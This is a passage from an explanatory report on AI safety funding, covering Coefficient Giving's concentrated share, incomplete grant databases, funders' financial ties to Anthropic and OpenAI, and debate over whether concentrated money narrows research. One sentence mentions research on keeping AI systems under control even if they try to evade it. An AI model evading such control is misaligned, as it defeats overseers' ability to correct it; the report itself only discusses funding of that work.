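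A good record may not be enough to get a grant renewed. According to the recruitment post, Coefficient sometimes leaves successful groups waiting because it lacks the staff to reassess them. Coefficient also concentrates on expanding the groups it thinks have performed best, so the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner modelled can happen without a company. A group that lost Coefficient's support in 2025 would have had to compete for the other $157 million in Manifund's list or turn to governments and companies. For this reason, many of Coefficient's leading grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere.

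### What grant databases show

Open Philanthropy's public database listed each grant's title, recipient, subject, amount and date. Joint labs seldom publish even this much about individual projects. The database did not include rejected proposals, so researchers could not use it alone to test whether Open Philanthropy favoured some topics or people.

The database is also incomplete. Berger counted more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, but by October 2026 the public list for Coefficient's main AI fund, which also pays for policy work, contained only 189 grants for that year. Manifund could not find the $160 million for Resolution in the database more than three months after the announcement. Coefficient adds some grants late and seems to reclassify others. According to its privacy policy, it also omits some grants when publishing them could put people at risk, for example in countries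 where their work is politically sensitive.

Smaller funders' records have similar gaps. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) warned that its grant list might omit recent awards. The database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million. NSF's records are more reliable, at least for public money.

### Ties to AI companies

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that he now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder.

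Several donors have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million funding round that the company announced in May 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so four of the funders in Manifund's list either invested in Anthropic themselves or had a main donor who did. Some may since have sold or given away their shares.

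In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. More recently, Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient for the OpenAI Foundation, and Michael Belinsky, who had led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, also joined the foundation. Grantmakers who might want such jobs have some of the same reasons to be tactful as doctoral students who hope to work for a sponsor.

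Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient belongs to one side, telling Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But outsiders can see little of how Coefficient handles individual conflicts. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close ties to the communities it funds. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organisation has generally not published relationships between its staff and grantees since August 2017, and that it removed most earlier disclosures, partly to protect privacy. A reply to a forum question that begins *Does Open Philanthropy have a public document regarding* said that staff with a conflict did not have to withdraw from a decision, but the reply dates from Karnofsky's time as chief executive and the rule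 may have changed.

Coefficient has a clearer policy on its investments. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures would keep shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and that the shares would go to the Against Malaria Foundation. If Coefficient put $20 million into a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, and a new law then required such tools, the malaria charity would profit and Coefficient would not. The policy, as Manifund describes it, does not cover shares that donors or staff own personally.

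Recipients can set their own limits on whose money they accept. METR, which tests advanced models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees.

### Industry money that arrives through another body

Companies and their founders can also fund researchers through an intermediary organisation. How much this protects the researchers' independence depends on who controls the money and whether the donors still profit from the company.

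The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first, so researchers could apply without any one company's permission. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The fund last announced grants in December 2025 and appears to be winding down.

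The OpenAI Foundation will soon be far larger. It is legally separate from the company but owns a stake in it that was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A 1% fall in the stake's value would cost the foundation $1.3 billion, about five times what Manifund expects it to give to AI safety in 2026. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the foundation's work on AI resilience, which includes model safety. The foundation has no open application route for AI safety and, by November 2026, had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June.

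Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. An adviser such as Coefficient or Longview could choose the recipients without telling the donors who had applied, but the donors would still have a conflict of interest because they own shares in Anthropic. Donations from the company's employees raise the same problem. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for non-profits that might review the company's safety claims.

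| Route | What separates company and researcher | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | An independent administrator until 2025 | The companies' association now manages the money |
| UK Alignment Project | A government institute runs the selection | Grant terms can depend on which partner pays |
| OpenAI Foundation | A separate legal body | A large shareholding, and a founder in charge of AI resilience |
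| Anthropic founders' pledges | Possibly an outside adviser | The donors' shares and jobs |
| Good Ventures and Schmidt Sciences | Fortunes from older companies, and professional grant staff | Donors' personal investments in AI |

### Does concentrated money narrow the field?

Critics argue that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have made its researchers think alike. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that makes this criticism and says outsiders' views suffered as a result. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares the funder Coefficient Giving to the only buyer in a market. If Coefficient misjudges an idea, the idea's supporters have few other funders to turn to.

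The funders also have people in common. Schmidt Sciences' advisory board for trustworthy AI includes Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient until 2025, and JueYan Zhang, who runs another fund on Manifund's list. Such overlap is to be expected in a small field, but a researcher whom one funder rejects may find that the next one takes advice from the same people.

Coefficient Giving accepts part of the criticism. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges Coefficient's "concentrated share" of the money and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it says Coefficient was slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. Zhang's fund supported some of that research before Coefficient caught up. This is good evidence that a second funder helps, though the alternatives can be tiny. The Corrigibility Research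 Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. The whole round was about a sixth of the average Coefficient technical grant.

Defenders mainly reply that these donors funded AI safety when hardly anyone else would. Coefficient began doing so in 2015. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. MATS cohorts have grown from five fellows to around 100, and the programme reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient also supported Redwood's early research on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade that control. The UK's AI Security Institute now works on this too.

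This reply is strongest for alignment and control, which philanthropists had been funding for years when NSF's safety programme and the British institute began in 2023. It is weaker for trustworthy AI as a whole, because companies and governments were also early to some of its topics. In 2016, DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI, and researchers at Google and OpenAI published an influential list of safety problems.

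The available data don't settle the argument. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. This fits the criticism, but the researchers' training could explain it just as well as their funding could. MATS's employment figure shows that its alumni stayed in the field, but not how many would have entered it anyway.

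More donors are arriving, but one funder may still provide most of the money, though a different one. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models future giving, and in its most optimistic scenario the OpenAI Foundation provides about 57% of the money. Grantees who now worry about depending on Coefficient would then depend on a foundation whose wealth is mostly shares in an AI company.

Researchers could use Coefficient's 2025 call to test whether a dominant funder changes what people study, by counting papers on its eight favourite topics and the ten unmarked ones before and after the call. Faster growth in the favourites would suggest that the funding influenced what people studied, unless Coefficient had picked subjects that were already about to become popular. As at the MIT–IBM lab, the best comparison would be between grant recipients and applicants who narrowly missed a grant, but only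 Coefficient knows who those applicants are.
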